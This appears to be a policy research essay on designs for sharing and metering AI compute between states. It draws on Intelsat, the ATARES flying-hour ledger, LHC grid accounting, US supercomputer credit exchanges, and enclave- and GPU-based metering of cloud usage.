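### Intelsat as a model for an AI project

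MacAskill and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, propose early Intelsat as one model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They argue that Intelsat is a useful precedent if governments build AGI together, but not that governments should do so. They find the politics of 1964 most useful: a small group of founders, weighted votes that kept the United States in control, special majorities that gave its allies some say, and a quick interim deal that left the harder questions for later. Negotiators reached a signed agreement only two years after an American law committed the country to a global system.

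They leave open what the voting shares should depend on. A follow-up note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), ties votes to equity and gives the United States 52%. It also proposes banning the training of the most advanced models outside the project. According to the note, its author does not currently plan to pursue this line of research further.

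The obvious worry about a multilateral AI project is security. A commenter on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for such a project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea unworkable. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. An AI project could share much less, for example by splitting a model's encrypted weights among the founders so that none held a usable copy. This would help prevent theft by a member, but members would also lose the kind of access to technology that was one of the reasons Europeans joined Intelsat.

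MacAskill and Hadshar concede other differences. AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so states may refuse to share it. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, which let Intelsat remain mostly commercial. Private companies own almost all GPUs, whereas in the 1960s the US government controlled every American launcher and had developed much of the early satellite technology. MacAskill and Hadshar think American dependence on allies, such as Taiwan for making chips and the Netherlands for chipmaking machines, could make an agreement more attractive to both sides, though perhaps slower to negotiate.

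If a compute pool tied votes to use, as Intelsat did, members could also gain votes by running jobs they did not need. On a full cluster, those jobs would displace other users' jobs. In the worked example, A doubled its use and nearly doubled its votes for an extra $1.6 million a year in net cost, plus $18.1 million for shares that earned a return. Intelsat's treaty limited the kinds of traffic that earned votes, but a pool could limit the kinds of job that counted only if it knew what its members were running.

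### Trading flying hours

States can also share equipment without owning it jointly. In 2001 seven European nations signed ATARES (Air Transport, Air-to-Air Refuelling and other Exchanges of Services), an arrangement under which air forces fly for one another without paying cash. It now has 28 European and NATO members, according to the European Air Transport Command (EATC), a joint headquarters that runs military transport flights for seven of them.

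The unit of account is the equivalent flying hour: the cost of flying a C-130 or C-160, two medium-sized military transport aircraft, for one hour. Every other aircraft has a factor that relates its cost to that reference:

hours credited = hours flown × cost of one hour on this aircraft ÷ cost of one hour on the reference aircraft

For example, Germany's A310, a large jet airliner, had a factor of 1.90 in 2013. If Germany flies it for ten hours on Norway's behalf, Germany gains 19 hours of credit and Norway owes 19 hours. Norway can repay this by flying a C-130 for 19 hours for any member, not only Germany. If it flies for Denmark, Norway's balance returns to zero and Denmark owes the group 19 hours. Germany can collect its 19 hours from any member with an available aircraft.

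*Military Airlift* (2013), a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives the 1.90 figure but reverses its meaning to 1.90 A310 hours for each C-130 hour. This is probably a mistake, since the factor compares operating costs and the A310 is the larger aircraft. On GAO's reading, Germany's ten hours would earn 5.3 hours of credit instead of 19. Two laboratories could make the same mistake with a chip rated at 0.15 of an H100, so an agreement should print the formula and a worked example beside the table of factors.

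Because the factor measures cost, it compensates the provider for what the flight consumed rather than for what the receiver got. If each nation's factor reflects its own costs, as GAO's reference to a German factor suggests, an air force that spends more to operate the same aircraft could earn more credit for an identical flight. The standard hour assumes a full load, and members use other factors when cargo takes up only part of an aircraft.

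### The ledger and its limits

A secretariat at the Movement Coordination Centre Europe (MCCE), at Eindhoven air base in the Netherlands, keeps the accounts. Members send it a form for each exchange, and it updates every nation's balance monthly, according to MCCE (2017). GAO describes one database for transport flights and another for refuelling, both feeding a third that holds the accounts. The centre commands no aircraft and depends on members' own reports, but the provider in each exchange wants the credit and the receiver takes on the debt, so each has a reason to object to a wrong entry.

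In April 2021, France needed to send a helicopter to an exercise in the United States, but its own A400M transport aircraft were busy. Planners at EATC found a German A400M, but Germany then needed it to carry pandemic aid to India. Within hours, they found Spanish A400M aircraft. Spain received credit in the ledger and France owed the same number of hours, according to Military Technology's *Reaching Out Through Pooling and Sharing* (2021). The rate had been fixed in advance, so nobody had to negotiate a price in those few days.

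But a credit did not entitle France, or any other member, to an aircraft, because an exchange takes place only if another member accepts the request. A nation with a large credit may be unable to spend it in a crisis, when every air force wants to keep its aircraft for itself. Owners of AI chips would probably do the same in a shortage, so credits in a compute pool would be worth more if members also had to reserve some capacity to honour them.

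Members may owe at most 500 equivalent hours, and a debt may stand for at most five years. GAO notes that a member that exceeds either limit may have to pay cash. EATC's *A debt paid is a friend kept* reports that EATC's own members exchanged 3,714 hours among themselves in 2012. That is about 740 hours for each of the five nations GAO listed as members the following year, so the 500-hour limit equals roughly eight months of an average member's use.

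The United States added its own limits in a law for fiscal year 2013, which allowed the Pentagon to join only if its balance stayed within 500 hours in either direction, and within 200 for refuelling. A cap on credit makes sense for a rich member with many aircraft, since a credit is an unsecured loan to the other members. US forces in Africa have since joined, according to AFRICOM's *CJTF-HOA succeeds in proof-of-concept mission for more efficient airlift with European partners*.

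Members can revise the rates without renegotiating the whole arrangement. The administrative rules and each nation's procedures are in annexes that members update regularly, and a board of national representatives reviews all ATARES matters once a year. Germany's factor applied only to 2013, which suggests that factors are revised annually. A new factor changes the credit for future flights but not existing balances, because the ledger records those in equivalent hours.

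GAO's account of the rules doesn't include one for settling the balance of a nation that leaves. The cash payment for overdue debts would be a natural way to do it, and the debt limit at least keeps the possible loss small. A departing creditor is in a weaker position because it has to find someone willing to fly for it before it goes. Intelsat's members had a formula and a timetable for leaving, and a compute pool would need both, especially if a member might leave over a political quarrel.

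A nation can let others use the credits it has earned. EATC's members have set aside some of their credits for the European Union's military staff, which can use them for transport and medical flights. Governments could give compute credits to a university or a poorer country in the same way.

The evidence that ATARES saves money is thin. Norway estimated that it saved €3 million to €3.5 million a year, and Sweden reported saving €1.2 million in total since joining in 2007. Turkey estimated that it saved €200,000 on one 70-ton shipment to Afghanistan. GAO did not see the calculations behind these figures, and neither the centre nor any member that GAO consulted had assessed the programme's overall cost-effectiveness. Still, membership has grown from seven nations to 28, which suggests that members think the programme is worth the effort.

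### Applying the two designs to compute

A state with no suitable chips could join a pool built like Intelsat by paying for a share. It would struggle in a barter pool built like ATARES because it would have nothing to lend and would soon reach its debt limit. For states that own clusters, barter requires much less than the Intelsat design. They keep control of their machines and need only a table of ratings, a ledger and someone to keep it.

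Both designs rely on the equipment holding its value reasonably well. Suppose a jointly owned cluster cost $400 million and the members write it off evenly over five years. After two years its book value is $240 million. If newer chips have cut its market value to $140 million, a member that raises its share from 5% to 9.52% pays $10.9 million for a stake worth $6.3 million. Members whose use is growing then subsidise those whose use is shrinking. The pool could revalue the chips at market prices for each reset, or write them off faster. Faster depreciation would raise the hourly price, but members whose shares matched their use would get the increase back as repaid capital.

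Barter has the opposite fault, because it favours debtors when the thing owed loses value. A C-130 will carry the same load in five years as it does today, so a creditor loses little by waiting. If the market price of an H100-hour fell by 30% a year, a laboratory that borrowed 500 hours and repaid them after five years would return about 17% of the value it had received. A compute ledger would need to require repayment within months, or it could record debts in money and use hours only to deliver the service.

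The centre at Eindhoven runs a second ledger, for lorries, trains and ships, whose unit may suit computing better than one based on flying hours. The unit is the cost of moving one standard container 100 kilometres by road. A haulier earns no extra credit for taking twice as long, whereas the provider of a slow aircraft earns credit for every hour it flies. A compute pool could likewise define its unit as a fixed piece of work, such as training a reference model for a set number of steps, and rate each cluster by how long it takes. Members would have to agree on the reference job and replace it as models changed. A cluster tuned for that job might also do worse on everything else.

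## Accounting for shared scientific computing, from 2000

Scientific computing grids resemble a shared AI cluster more closely than satellites or transport aircraft do. A grid links computers at many institutions so that researchers at any of them can use the others' machines. The largest is the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which processes data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. It combines about 1.3 million processor cores at 164 data centres, according to *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (2025). A core is the part of an ordinary processor that runs one stream of instructions.

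Each country buys and runs its own machines, and four large experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, send jobs to them. The countries contribute according to the size of their research communities. They could have compared what each one spends, but they buy and operate computers in such different ways that the costs are hard to compare. As Giordano, Barbet and colleagues (2023), in *HEPScore*, explain, they compare the processing power each site delivers instead:

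delivered work = processor time used × benchmark score

The benchmark is a standard set of programs, and the score shows how fast a machine runs them.

### From a batch log to the accounting portal

Suppose a simulation for ATLAS runs on eight cores for ten hours at a site in Italy. The site's batch system, the software that queues and starts jobs, logs the start and end times, the processor time and the local account that ran the job. Usage is metered from this log, which the site owns.

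A program called APEL then reads the log, adds the user's identity and writes a usage record (Gordon and Pullinger, *APEL for Accounting*). In the strict sense, a usage record is a job record in a fixed file format drawn up by the Open Grid Forum, a standards body (Piro, 2009, *Resource Usage Accounting in Grid Computing*). Sites run different grid software, so the central repository needs a common format to combine their records. The repository has been in service since 2004, and by the time of Gordon and Pullinger's talk it held data on 2.5 billion jobs.

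The site sends its records through a messaging service to the repository. According to EGI (2024), a European federation of research computing centres, the repository adds up the usage from all centres and passes the totals to an online portal. The simulation's 80 core-hours appear there only as part of ATLAS's total for one Italian site.

The identity attached to each job determines which experiment's total it counts toward. Jobs used to carry certificates that named the experiment in a consistent way, but the grid is moving to a newer kind of digital credential. Dack (2025) explains that the original plan was to identify the experiment by the credential's issuer, but some issuers serve several communities, so the developers had to rethink the method. A mistake at this step would move hours from one experiment's account to another's without changing the site's total.

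Sites can also add up their own jobs and send only summaries. By June 2026, 135 of 141 sites did so, according to Corbett's *Accounting plans for the ENSURE project* (2026). A summary reveals less about individual users, but the repository can't check the addition. AUDITOR, a newer accounting program, keeps the individual records at the site for debugging, according to the minutes of a WLCG accounting meeting. Few people seem to want the detail. WLCG's *Integration of the new benchmark in the accounting workflow* reports that nobody replied when the accounting team asked whether anyone needed user-level accounts or individual job records in the portal.

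### Weighting processor time by a benchmark

A new core does more physics computing in an hour than an old one. If the grid counted only hours, a country with slow machines would get the same credit for less work. Most sites own several generations of server, so each site reports an average score, weighted by the number of servers of each type.

Suppose the Italian site has 300 older servers that score 10 per core and 100 newer ones that score 18, all with the same number of cores:

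site score = (300 × 10 + 100 × 18) ÷ 400 = 12

work credited = 80 core-hours × 12 = 960 HEPScore-hours

The simulation actually received 800 HEPScore-hours if it ran on an older server and 1,440 if it ran on a newer one. These accounting errors roughly cancel over thousands of jobs, as long as every experiment gets a similar mix of servers. If LHCb's jobs always ran on the older servers, the accounts would overstate the computing it received.

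The benchmark has changed several times because processors and physics software change. In 2005 the LHC experiments planned their computing with an industry benchmark for integer arithmetic. From about that year, physicists reported a growing gap between its scores and the speed of their own programs, according to *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting of WLCG computing* (2020). In 2009 the grid switched to HEP-SPEC06, which used the programs from a newer industry suite that most resembled physics software.

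HEP-SPEC06 also became outdated. Its programs were 32-bit and single-threaded, and its scores predicted the speed of newer versions of the experiments' software less accurately. Support for the underlying suite also ended. The physicists decided against the obvious replacement, the industry's 2017 suite, because its results correlated so closely with the old ones that switching would have changed little, and every site would have had to buy a licence. They instead built a benchmark from their own programs, HEPScore23, and released it in April 2023.

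HEPScore23 runs seven programs: two from ATLAS, two from CMS and one each from ALICE, LHCb and Belle II, an experiment in Japan. Each program runs three times, which takes about three and a half hours in total on the reference server. Repeated runs on the same machine agree to within 1%. All seven programs count equally, so ATLAS and CMS each have twice as much influence on the unit as each of the others, but the working group tried other weightings and found little difference.

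To keep the accounts continuous, the group set HEPScore23 equal to HEP-SPEC06 on one reference server at CERN. On other machines, HEPScore23 tends to be lower than HEP-SPEC06 on older servers and to rise relative to it on newer ones. Sites did not have to retest machines they already owned, so an old server can keep its higher HEP-SPEC06 rating until the site retires it. WLCG (2024) describes accounts that accept either score and can show how much of the usage each one covers.

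### Pledges and delivery

Each year the countries pledge capacity for the next one. Pledges for 2027 were due on 14 September 2026, according to the minutes of the WLCG Management Board. A processing pledge uses the same unit as the benchmark, so it converts directly into an amount of work. If the Italian site pledges a capacity of 120,000, then in a 30-day month of 720 hours it has promised:

120,000 × 720 = 86.4 million HEPScore-hours

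At the site's score of 12, this takes 10,000 cores running continuously. If the accounts show 90 million HEPScore-hours, the site has delivered 104% of its pledge.

The accounting team publishes the figures monthly and sends them to the funding agencies. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group, made up of scientists from the contributing countries and CERN, then compares past usage with the experiments' requests for the following year. CERN (2023) describes the group's role as advising the review board that considers computing resources. The group sends the experiments written questions and meets their computing managers before making recommendations.

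In 2023 the experiments used 13.9 million HEP-SPEC06-years of processing, equal to about 1.5 million cores running all year, according to Sinervo (2024), who chaired the group. CERN supplied 20%, the large regional centres 30% and smaller centres 50%. All four experiments used well over the pledged amount by running jobs on idle capacity.

A country that falls short has to explain itself to the others. In 2026 the grid's overview board fully endorsed a new regional centre in Bucharest but had doubts about one that Serbia had proposed. Serbia had missed the meeting, and CMS, the experiment that the centre would serve, reported no contact with Serbia since the previous meeting. The board already had a written report from Serbia, but it decided to ask for closer contact with CMS, a new schedule and a full report at the next meeting, according to the WLCG Management Board's minutes.

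Very little of this requires cash. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden run one regional centre with sites in all four countries. The sites supply processors and storage in kind, and the countries' funding bodies pay into a common budget for staff, software, management and network costs. The budget for 2025 was 15.4 million Norwegian kroner, and the sites met their pledges that year, according to NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier-1 facility*. About 1.7 million kroner of the year's spending was for work done in 2024, because partner institutions can take months to send invoices.

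### Finding errors and missing records

A site's figures can be wrong because records never arrived, the benchmark score is out of date or somebody exaggerated. The score is the easiest figure to exaggerate, since it multiplies everything else. If the Italian site reported a score of 13 instead of 12, its credited work would rise by 8% without the site running any more jobs.

ATLAS now checks for this by running the benchmark on the live grid, alongside its normal work, and comparing the results with the scores that sites report. This is a better test than a score from the day the server arrived, because it measures the machine as ATLAS receives it. The method is much like the surprise tests that Li and colleagues propose for AI chips.

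Missing records are a more routine problem. According to APEL (2026), better monitoring lets its team notice faults earlier and follow them up with the sites. When sites failed to report benchmark scores, the accounting team wrote a technical guide and sent a message encouraging them to report. The scrutiny group sometimes examines the records too. CERN (2024) reports that the experiments have to adjust the accounting data to describe their use properly, and that the group finds the information they provide accurate. This finding is reassuring about the experiments' reports, but it is not an audit of the sites' logs.

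In Italy, an accounting service called DGAS kept each usage record in two ledgers, one for the user's side and one for the site's. *Operations structure for the management, control and support of the INFN-GRID/Grid.It production* describes how the operators tested the service by sending a simple job to every site and checking that the record appeared. The two ledgers held copies of the same record, so they were a weaker check than the railways' black and red forms, which clerks at two different stations filled in.

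A replacement for APEL, whose current design dates from 2006, should make checks easier. The three-year EU-funded project that Corbett describes was due to begin in September 2026, with a budget of about €5 million. Sites would send data directly to the new system and get an error message if the data had a problem. From 2028 they would check their own totals every month, and from 2029 the system would also compare those totals with the experiments' accounts. The comparison is the most valuable step because the experiments can keep their accounts without relying on the sites' logs.

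### GPUs in the grid's accounts

The grid's accounting was developed for ordinary processors, and its support for GPUs is still incomplete. A task force has agreed on a usage record for GPUs in research clouds, according to EGI's *Cloud Accounting*. In January 2026, APEL listed accelerator accounting for IRIS, a British research computing partnership, as still to be deployed. Corbett's planned system would accept summaries for GPUs as well as processors, storage and networks.

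A record of GPU-hours doesn't show how much each hour should count. HEPScore23 can't provide that weighting because it rates CPUs, both x86 and ARM. Physicists could build a GPU benchmark in the same way if their GPU programs were similar enough. AI developers would find it harder to agree on one benchmark, because training and inference strain different parts of the chip. The EU's 2026 tender for AI gigafactories uses its own chip index.

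### Exchange rates between American machines

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded a varied collection of academic supercomputers since 1985, through programmes including TeraGrid, XSEDE and now ACCESS. Researchers apply for computing time and do not pay for it. Under TeraGrid and XSEDE, they mostly received core-hours on a named machine. This became a problem when that machine was full or about to be retired, because staff had to move the award to another.

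A manual from XSEDE explains how they converted it. They gave each machine a weighting factor based on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves large sets of linear equations:

weighting factor = LINPACK speed ÷ (number of processors × 191 million operations per second)

hours on machine B = hours on machine A × factor of A ÷ factor of B

The 191 million is the speed of one processor in a Cray X-MP, a supercomputer from the 1980s. Kraken, which entered service in 2009, had a factor of 44.016, and Comet, from 2015, had a factor of 133.016. A researcher with 100,000 core-hours left on Kraken would therefore get about 33,100 on Comet.

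*Performance Comparison of Scientific Applications on Cray Architectures* (You, Budiardja and colleagues) tested such rates with six scientific programs on three Cray machines. Under the LINPACK rate, one core-hour on Darter, the newest machine, was worth 2.06 on Kraken. Five of the six programs did better than the LINPACK rates implied. GYRO, which simulates fusion plasmas, needed about a tenth as many core-hours on Darter as on Kraken, largely because of Darter's faster network. A GYRO user who gave up 1,000 hours on Kraken would have received 485 on Darter, enough for almost five times as much work. NAMD, a molecular simulation program, gained less than the rate implied. It was also the most heavily used program on XSEDE machines such as Kraken, so many users who traded Kraken hours for Darter hours at the official rate would have been able to do less work than before.

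XSEDE sensibly let researchers run their own program on both machines, and staff would then use the measured ratio instead of the official rate. Researchers had a reason to do this only if the official rate was unfavourable to them, so these exceptions would tend to reduce the computing time available in the pool. Machine operators could also replace the LINPACK factor if it gave a misleading result.

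The core-hour then stopped being a common unit. Some machines had GPUs, others were allocated by memory rather than by cores, and the operator of Stampede-2, the largest machine in the programme, chose to allocate whole servers by the hour. By 2018 XSEDE was awarding GPU-hours, terabyte-hours and node-hours side by side. In reports covering all of them, it converted the units to dollars by dividing the cost of buying and running each machine by the units it would supply over its lifetime. Suppose a 500-server machine costs $20 million over four years and is available to researchers 80% of the time. It would supply 14 million node-hours at about $1.43 each. The 80% figure can also account for an owner keeping part of the machine for other users, much as European governments divide access time on EuroHPC supercomputers.

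LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, uses a similar notional price. It multiplies each cluster's hours by a factor, such as 1.46 for its own cluster at Caltech, and values the result at $0.02 per unit.

### Credits that researchers can spend

ACCESS brought back a common unit, but its value depends partly on the market. Smaller projects receive up to 400,000, 1.5 million or 3 million credits, depending on their type. Researchers then exchange the credits for time on particular machines. One credit is worth roughly one core-hour or one gigabyte of storage, and a GPU-hour takes more credits, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. The largest projects still apply for time on named machines.

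Each machine's operator sets its own rate, and the published formula is simple:

machine hours = credits ÷ exchange rate

At a rate of 50 credits per GPU-hour, 100,000 credits buy 2,000 GPU-hours. ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation* describes a pilot that lets operators offer temporary discounts to attract users to an underused machine. A discount to 40 credits per GPU-hour would raise the amount to 2,500 GPU-hours. A researcher who exchanges credits during the discount can use the hours after it ends. Researchers can also convert unused time back into credits, according to *ACCESS allocation management*, the Zwicky Transient Facility's guide for members of its astronomy project.

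An operator can also reduce or refuse an exchange because the machine is busy or unsuitable for the work. Like an ATARES credit for aircraft, a compute credit therefore doesn't guarantee access to a GPU. The compute credit is easier to use, though, because the researcher can look up the rate in advance and try another machine.

After the exchange, each machine deducts hours by its own rules. Jetstream2, a research cloud, charges 1 credit for an hour on one ordinary virtual core and 2 credits on its GPU machines. It charges 75% of the normal rate for a suspended machine and 50% for a stopped one. Delta, a GPU cluster in Illinois, charges for what a job reserves, whether or not the job uses it. On one type of Delta server, each A100 GPU comes with 16 processor cores and 62.5 gigabytes of memory, according to NCSA's *Job Accounting*. A job that asks for one GPU and 125 gigabytes is charged for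 two GPUs because it leaves another GPU without its share of memory. NCSA's *Delta Allocations* explains that Delta adjusts the charge for other kinds of GPU according to their relative cost.

These credits only ration computing. NSF grants pay for the machines, so an operator that sets its rate too low gets a long queue but loses no money.

### Grid banks and auctions

In the early 2000s several groups wanted to go further and give grids a currency that owners could earn. Barmouta and Buyya, in *GridBank*, designed a bank for the purpose. A user's software agrees a price with the owner of a machine and asks the bank for a cheque made out to that owner. The bank locks enough of the user's balance to cover the cheque, so the owner knows that it will be paid. When the job ends, a meter at the site produces a usage record, and the owner's software multiplies each item by its agreed price:

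charge = processor hours × price + memory × hours × price + data transferred × price + other items

The owner signs the calculation and sends it to the bank with the cheque. The bank pays and keeps the usage record as evidence. The record includes the job's number on the local machine, so the parties can trace the job in a dispute. *Economic-based Distributed Resource Management and Scheduling for Grid Computing*, Buyya's doctoral thesis, adds a check on the owner by having the user's software keep its own record of each job, which it can compare with the charge.

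GridBank could also work as a barter scheme. Each member would start with credits based on the value of its machines, then earn more by running other members' jobs. Barmouta and Buyya saw that credits might pile up with members that had no use for them, while members with work to do ran out. They wanted a community authority to control prices so that each member earned about as much as it spent. They left the community to decide how the authority should value a machine. They also put off the question of how two banks would settle with each other, which two states with separate ledgers would need to answer. The paper presents a design but reports no trial with real users.

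Elmroth, Gardfjäll and colleagues set out the problem of accounting for use of Sweden's computing grid in *A Coordinated Accounting Solution for SweGrid* (2003), a draft that begins with an inventory of the sites' schedulers and usage tracking. Their SweGrid Accounting System, built for a working grid, gave research projects a quota that they could spend on any of the grid's clusters. Each cluster checked the quota with the system's bank before running a job. A national committee granted the quotas as allowances, so sites earned no money by accepting jobs. The system later took on a metering role as well, collecting usage records nationally and passing them on to APEL, as NorduGrid's *Accounting* describes.

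Researchers at HP Labs tried auctions. In Tycoon, each computer runs its own auction, and users bid credits over a period of time. The computer divides its processor among them in proportion to their bids per second:

user's share = user's bid per second ÷ sum of all bids per second

If one user bids 90 credits and another bids 10, both over 1,000 seconds, they get 90% and 10% of the processor. A user who needs only half of their share pays only half of their bid. The computer recalculates the shares every ten seconds, and users can leave a bid standing for as long as they like, so they don't have to watch the auction.

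An early paper called *Tycoon* found in simulations that a market gave users more total value than a fixed division of the machines. In a later paper of the same name, Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues described a prototype they built on 22 computers in Palo Alto and Bristol. It could reallocate all of them in under 30 seconds and slowed a typical job by less than 5%. Limited tests suggested that it could handle 500 computers with 24 active users. These results show that an auction can run quickly and with little overhead. They are weaker evidence that owners would want one, because the prototype's market covered only processor time and its credits had no stated value elsewhere.

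Tycoon also let a user alone on a machine bid almost nothing and still get all of it, a flaw that would matter to the machine's owner. Lai and colleagues considered a more elaborate auction that would give users no reason to bid less than the computing was worth to them, but it needed much more calculation, and users would no longer have paid the same price for the same amount of processor time. They knew of no computing market in operation at the time, and blamed this on earlier designs that made users bid constantly or wait a long time for a machine.

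The LHC grid had a more basic reason to do without a market. Its customers are the experiments, and physicists from all the contributing countries share the results. If an Italian site runs a simulation for ATLAS, no other country owes Italy anything, because ATLAS's Italian members get the results too. The countries therefore only need to compare contributions. A bank would have needed a price for every machine, and the countries had chosen to avoid comparing costs that way. *Resource Usage Accounting in Grid Computing* accordingly defines accounting as gathering, processing and reporting usage, with payment optional.

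### Why sites could keep their own meters

The LHC grid has let sites measure their own contributions for more than 20 years, which the railways never did. A site gains little by exaggerating. It isn't paid by the hour, and in 2023 the experiments ran far more work than the sites had pledged, so most sites probably had no shortfall to hide. A site that did fall short could avoid some embarrassment by adding a few per cent to its score in a monthly table, but it would risk its standing with colleagues it must work with for decades.

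The experiments that use the grid also have little to keep secret. They publish their results, and NordForsk notes that the data its centre handles is not sensitive. Anyone can see how many hours ATLAS used in Italy without learning anything ATLAS wants to hide. The experiments can therefore let outsiders compare the experiments' job records with the sites' accounts.

I think this is better evidence that the participants can live with the meters' errors than that the meters are accurate, since systematic independent checks are recent and some are still only planned. An AI pool would have much more at stake. At the July 2026 Amazon price of $6.88 per GPU-hour, an 8% overstatement on 1,000 H100s would be worth about $13,000 a day. A developer could still compare the bill with its own log of the jobs it sent, as the LHC experiments can. But a third member that wanted to check the pool's total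 would need to see both sides' logs, which would reveal how much computing a rival was using and when.

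## Proving a bill without revealing the usage, from 2009

Sites on the LHC grid could keep their own meters because nobody paid them by the hour. Commercial clouds do charge by the hour, and the company that sends the bill also owns the machines and runs the meter, while the customer sees only what comes back over the network. *A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) explains why their disputes are hard to settle. The provider doesn't know what the customer's program should do, and the customer can't inspect the provider's machines. When something goes wrong, each suspects the other, but neither can prove its case to a judge.

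Haeberlen wanted clouds to offer an audit function that a customer could call for any past period. It would return either an all-clear or evidence that the provider had broken the agreement, which a third party could check without trusting either side. It should never report a breach that did not happen, a guarantee Haeberlen thought essential because providers would refuse to join without it.

To make an audit possible, each machine would log everything it received and sent, in a form that exposes later tampering, with timestamps from an outside service. An auditor could then run the recorded inputs on a second machine and compare the outputs. In an experiment that Haeberlen cites, recording a machine that ran a web-server benchmark produced 1.4 gigabytes of log a day and slowed the machine by less than 5%. For AI, the replay would be the main burden, because replaying a 24,000 GPU-hour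 run would take another 24,000 GPU-hours. An auditor would probably have to settle for a few hours chosen at random, and would also need the laboratory's program and data. Haeberlen would keep a separate log for each customer and show it to nobody else. This protects customers from one another but doesn't help a pool member that wants proof of what the others used.

In 2011, Vyas Sekar and Petros Maniatis separated the question of whether a job really consumed the resources on its bill from the question of whether it should have consumed them. Suppose a laboratory's job needs 10 hours on a healthy network, but the operator lets the network get congested and the job takes 12. A bill for 12 hours is accurate, but the laboratory can fairly object to the extra two. A bill for 14 hours is false. The second question is harder to answer, because someone has to know what the job would have needed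 under the agreed conditions.

### Counting inside a protected processor

One way to answer the first question is to put the meter where neither side can alter it. Intel's SGX, a feature of some of its processors, creates enclaves, which are protected areas of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The processor can also sign an attestation that identifies the exact program inside the enclave. A customer and an operator who have both read the metering program can therefore check that the machine is running it.

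In *S-FaaS*, Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2018) built such a meter for clouds that rent out computing one short function at a time. These functions often run for less than a second, so the meter has to be precise. It also needs a clock, but the operator's operating system controls the obvious ones.

S-FaaS makes its own clock by running two threads on one processor core. One runs the customer's function while the other counts ticks by repeating a loop of known length. If the operating system interrupts the function, the processor writes to memory that the counting thread is monitoring, which cancels the current tick and stops the count until the function resumes. An operator therefore can't increase the bill by pausing the function. If it interrupts the counting thread instead, it loses time it was entitled to charge for, so the measured time is always a lower bound on the time used.

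The customer might cheat too, since its function runs in the same enclave as the meter. S-FaaS runs the function in an interpreter that prevents it from accessing the meter's memory. When the function finishes, the enclave signs a record of the compute time, the length of a tick, the memory used over time and the bytes sent and received. A second enclave gives the signing key only to enclaves that run the approved program. The record also includes a tag that the function produces, for example from the user's encrypted credentials, so the operator can't run the function without a request and charge for it.

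On five test programs, metering added 5.3% to the running time, or 6.3% with encryption and a signed receipt. The baseline was the same programs already running inside an enclave, so these figures leave out the time the enclave itself adds. They also leave out the counting thread, which occupies the core's second hardware thread for the whole job. Alder and colleagues say that some clouds switch off the second thread anyway for performance reasons.

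*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) counts instructions instead of relying on clocks. The customer first compiles its program to WebAssembly, a portable format originally designed for web browsers. A tool then inserts a counter into the program. Suppose the program runs 3 instructions, takes a branch of either 2 or 5, and ends with 4 more. The total is 9 or 12, so the tool can insert two counter updates instead of four, one adding 3 on the long branch and one adding 9 at the end. AccTEE also records memory use and the bytes that pass in and out. In the full design, one enclave inserts the counter and signs the result, and another runs the program and issues the usage log. The prototype used an enclave only for the second step.

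The instruction count is the same whether a machine is fast, slow or overloaded, so a customer does not pay more when the operator's equipment performs badly. AccTEE therefore also answers part of the second question. Most instructions take fewer than ten processor cycles, but some divisions and square roots take more than 50, so AccTEE gives each type a weight. Weights can't correct for differences in memory access. In tests, reading from random places in memory took up to 1,700 times as many cycles as reading in sequence, and nobody can predict which pattern a program will follow. An operator that charged by the instruction would lose money on programs that read from scattered places in memory.

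The optimised counter slowed 29 numerical programs by 4% on average, and its largest slowdown in any test was 10%. The enclave itself slowed programs much more. They took 2.1 times as long inside it as they did directly on the machine, compared with 1.1 times for WebAssembly alone. The slowdown was worst for programs that needed more than the 93 megabytes of protected memory. In the test closest to AI, an image classifier, a simple counter slowed the program by 34% and the optimised one by 4%.

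In *VeriCount*, Tople, Park and colleagues measured an even lower average overhead of 3.62%. But the design uses SGX's built-in clock, and Goltzsche and colleagues found that a dishonest operator can delay the clock's readings to make a job look longer than it was.

### What a GPU can attest

Enclaves with 93 megabytes of memory are far too small for a modern language model. Nvidia extended hardware protection to GPUs with the H100. The laboratory's job runs in a confidential virtual machine. The host's processor encrypts the machine's memory, and data travels encrypted between the machine and the GPU. Before sending anything secret, the laboratory sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns an attestation, a signed report that contains the number and fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings. The laboratory checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates and the fingerprints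 against published values.

A valid report proves that a genuine chip, with known firmware and its protection switched on, answered this request, but not how much work the chip did. If all 1,000 chips in a cluster answer at nine in the morning, they may spend the rest of the day on the laboratory's job, at 40% of peak or at 20%, or they may sit idle. The laboratory could repeat the request at unpredictable times, and a full set of answers would be good evidence that the operator had reserved 24,000 GPU-hours for it, but no evidence that the chips had been used.

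To prove use, a counting program has to run inside the protected environment, so that attestation can verify the program and its count can be trusted. AccTEE's counter would miss most of an AI job because it does not track processing outside the WebAssembly program, and a training run does nearly all its arithmetic in separate programs on the GPU. A GPU meter would have to record those programs and be protected from both the laboratory and the operator.

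Two papers from 2026 address related problems. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* describes a confidential virtual machine that several parties share, with a WebAssembly barrier around each party. The design protects the parties from one another but doesn't meter them, whereas AccTEE metered a single customer. States that share a cluster would want both protection and metering. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* links each charge on a token-based bill to a registered model and a particular run. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also need both a count and an attestation.

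Attestation also depends on a third party, the chip's manufacturer. S-FaaS users rely on an Intel service to confirm that an enclave is genuine, and users of a protected GPU rely on Nvidia's keys. A company may accept this more easily than a state in a dispute with the United States. The operator also has physical access to the machines. Alder and colleagues warn that if someone physically breaks into one enclave, the provider may have to withdraw a signing key that many others share. Like Goltzsche and colleagues, they leave aside attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or memory traffic. Protected metering should therefore deter a cloud company from padding its bills, since it would lose customers if exposed, but it's weaker against a host state with the time and equipment to attack its own hardware.

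### Committing to a reading

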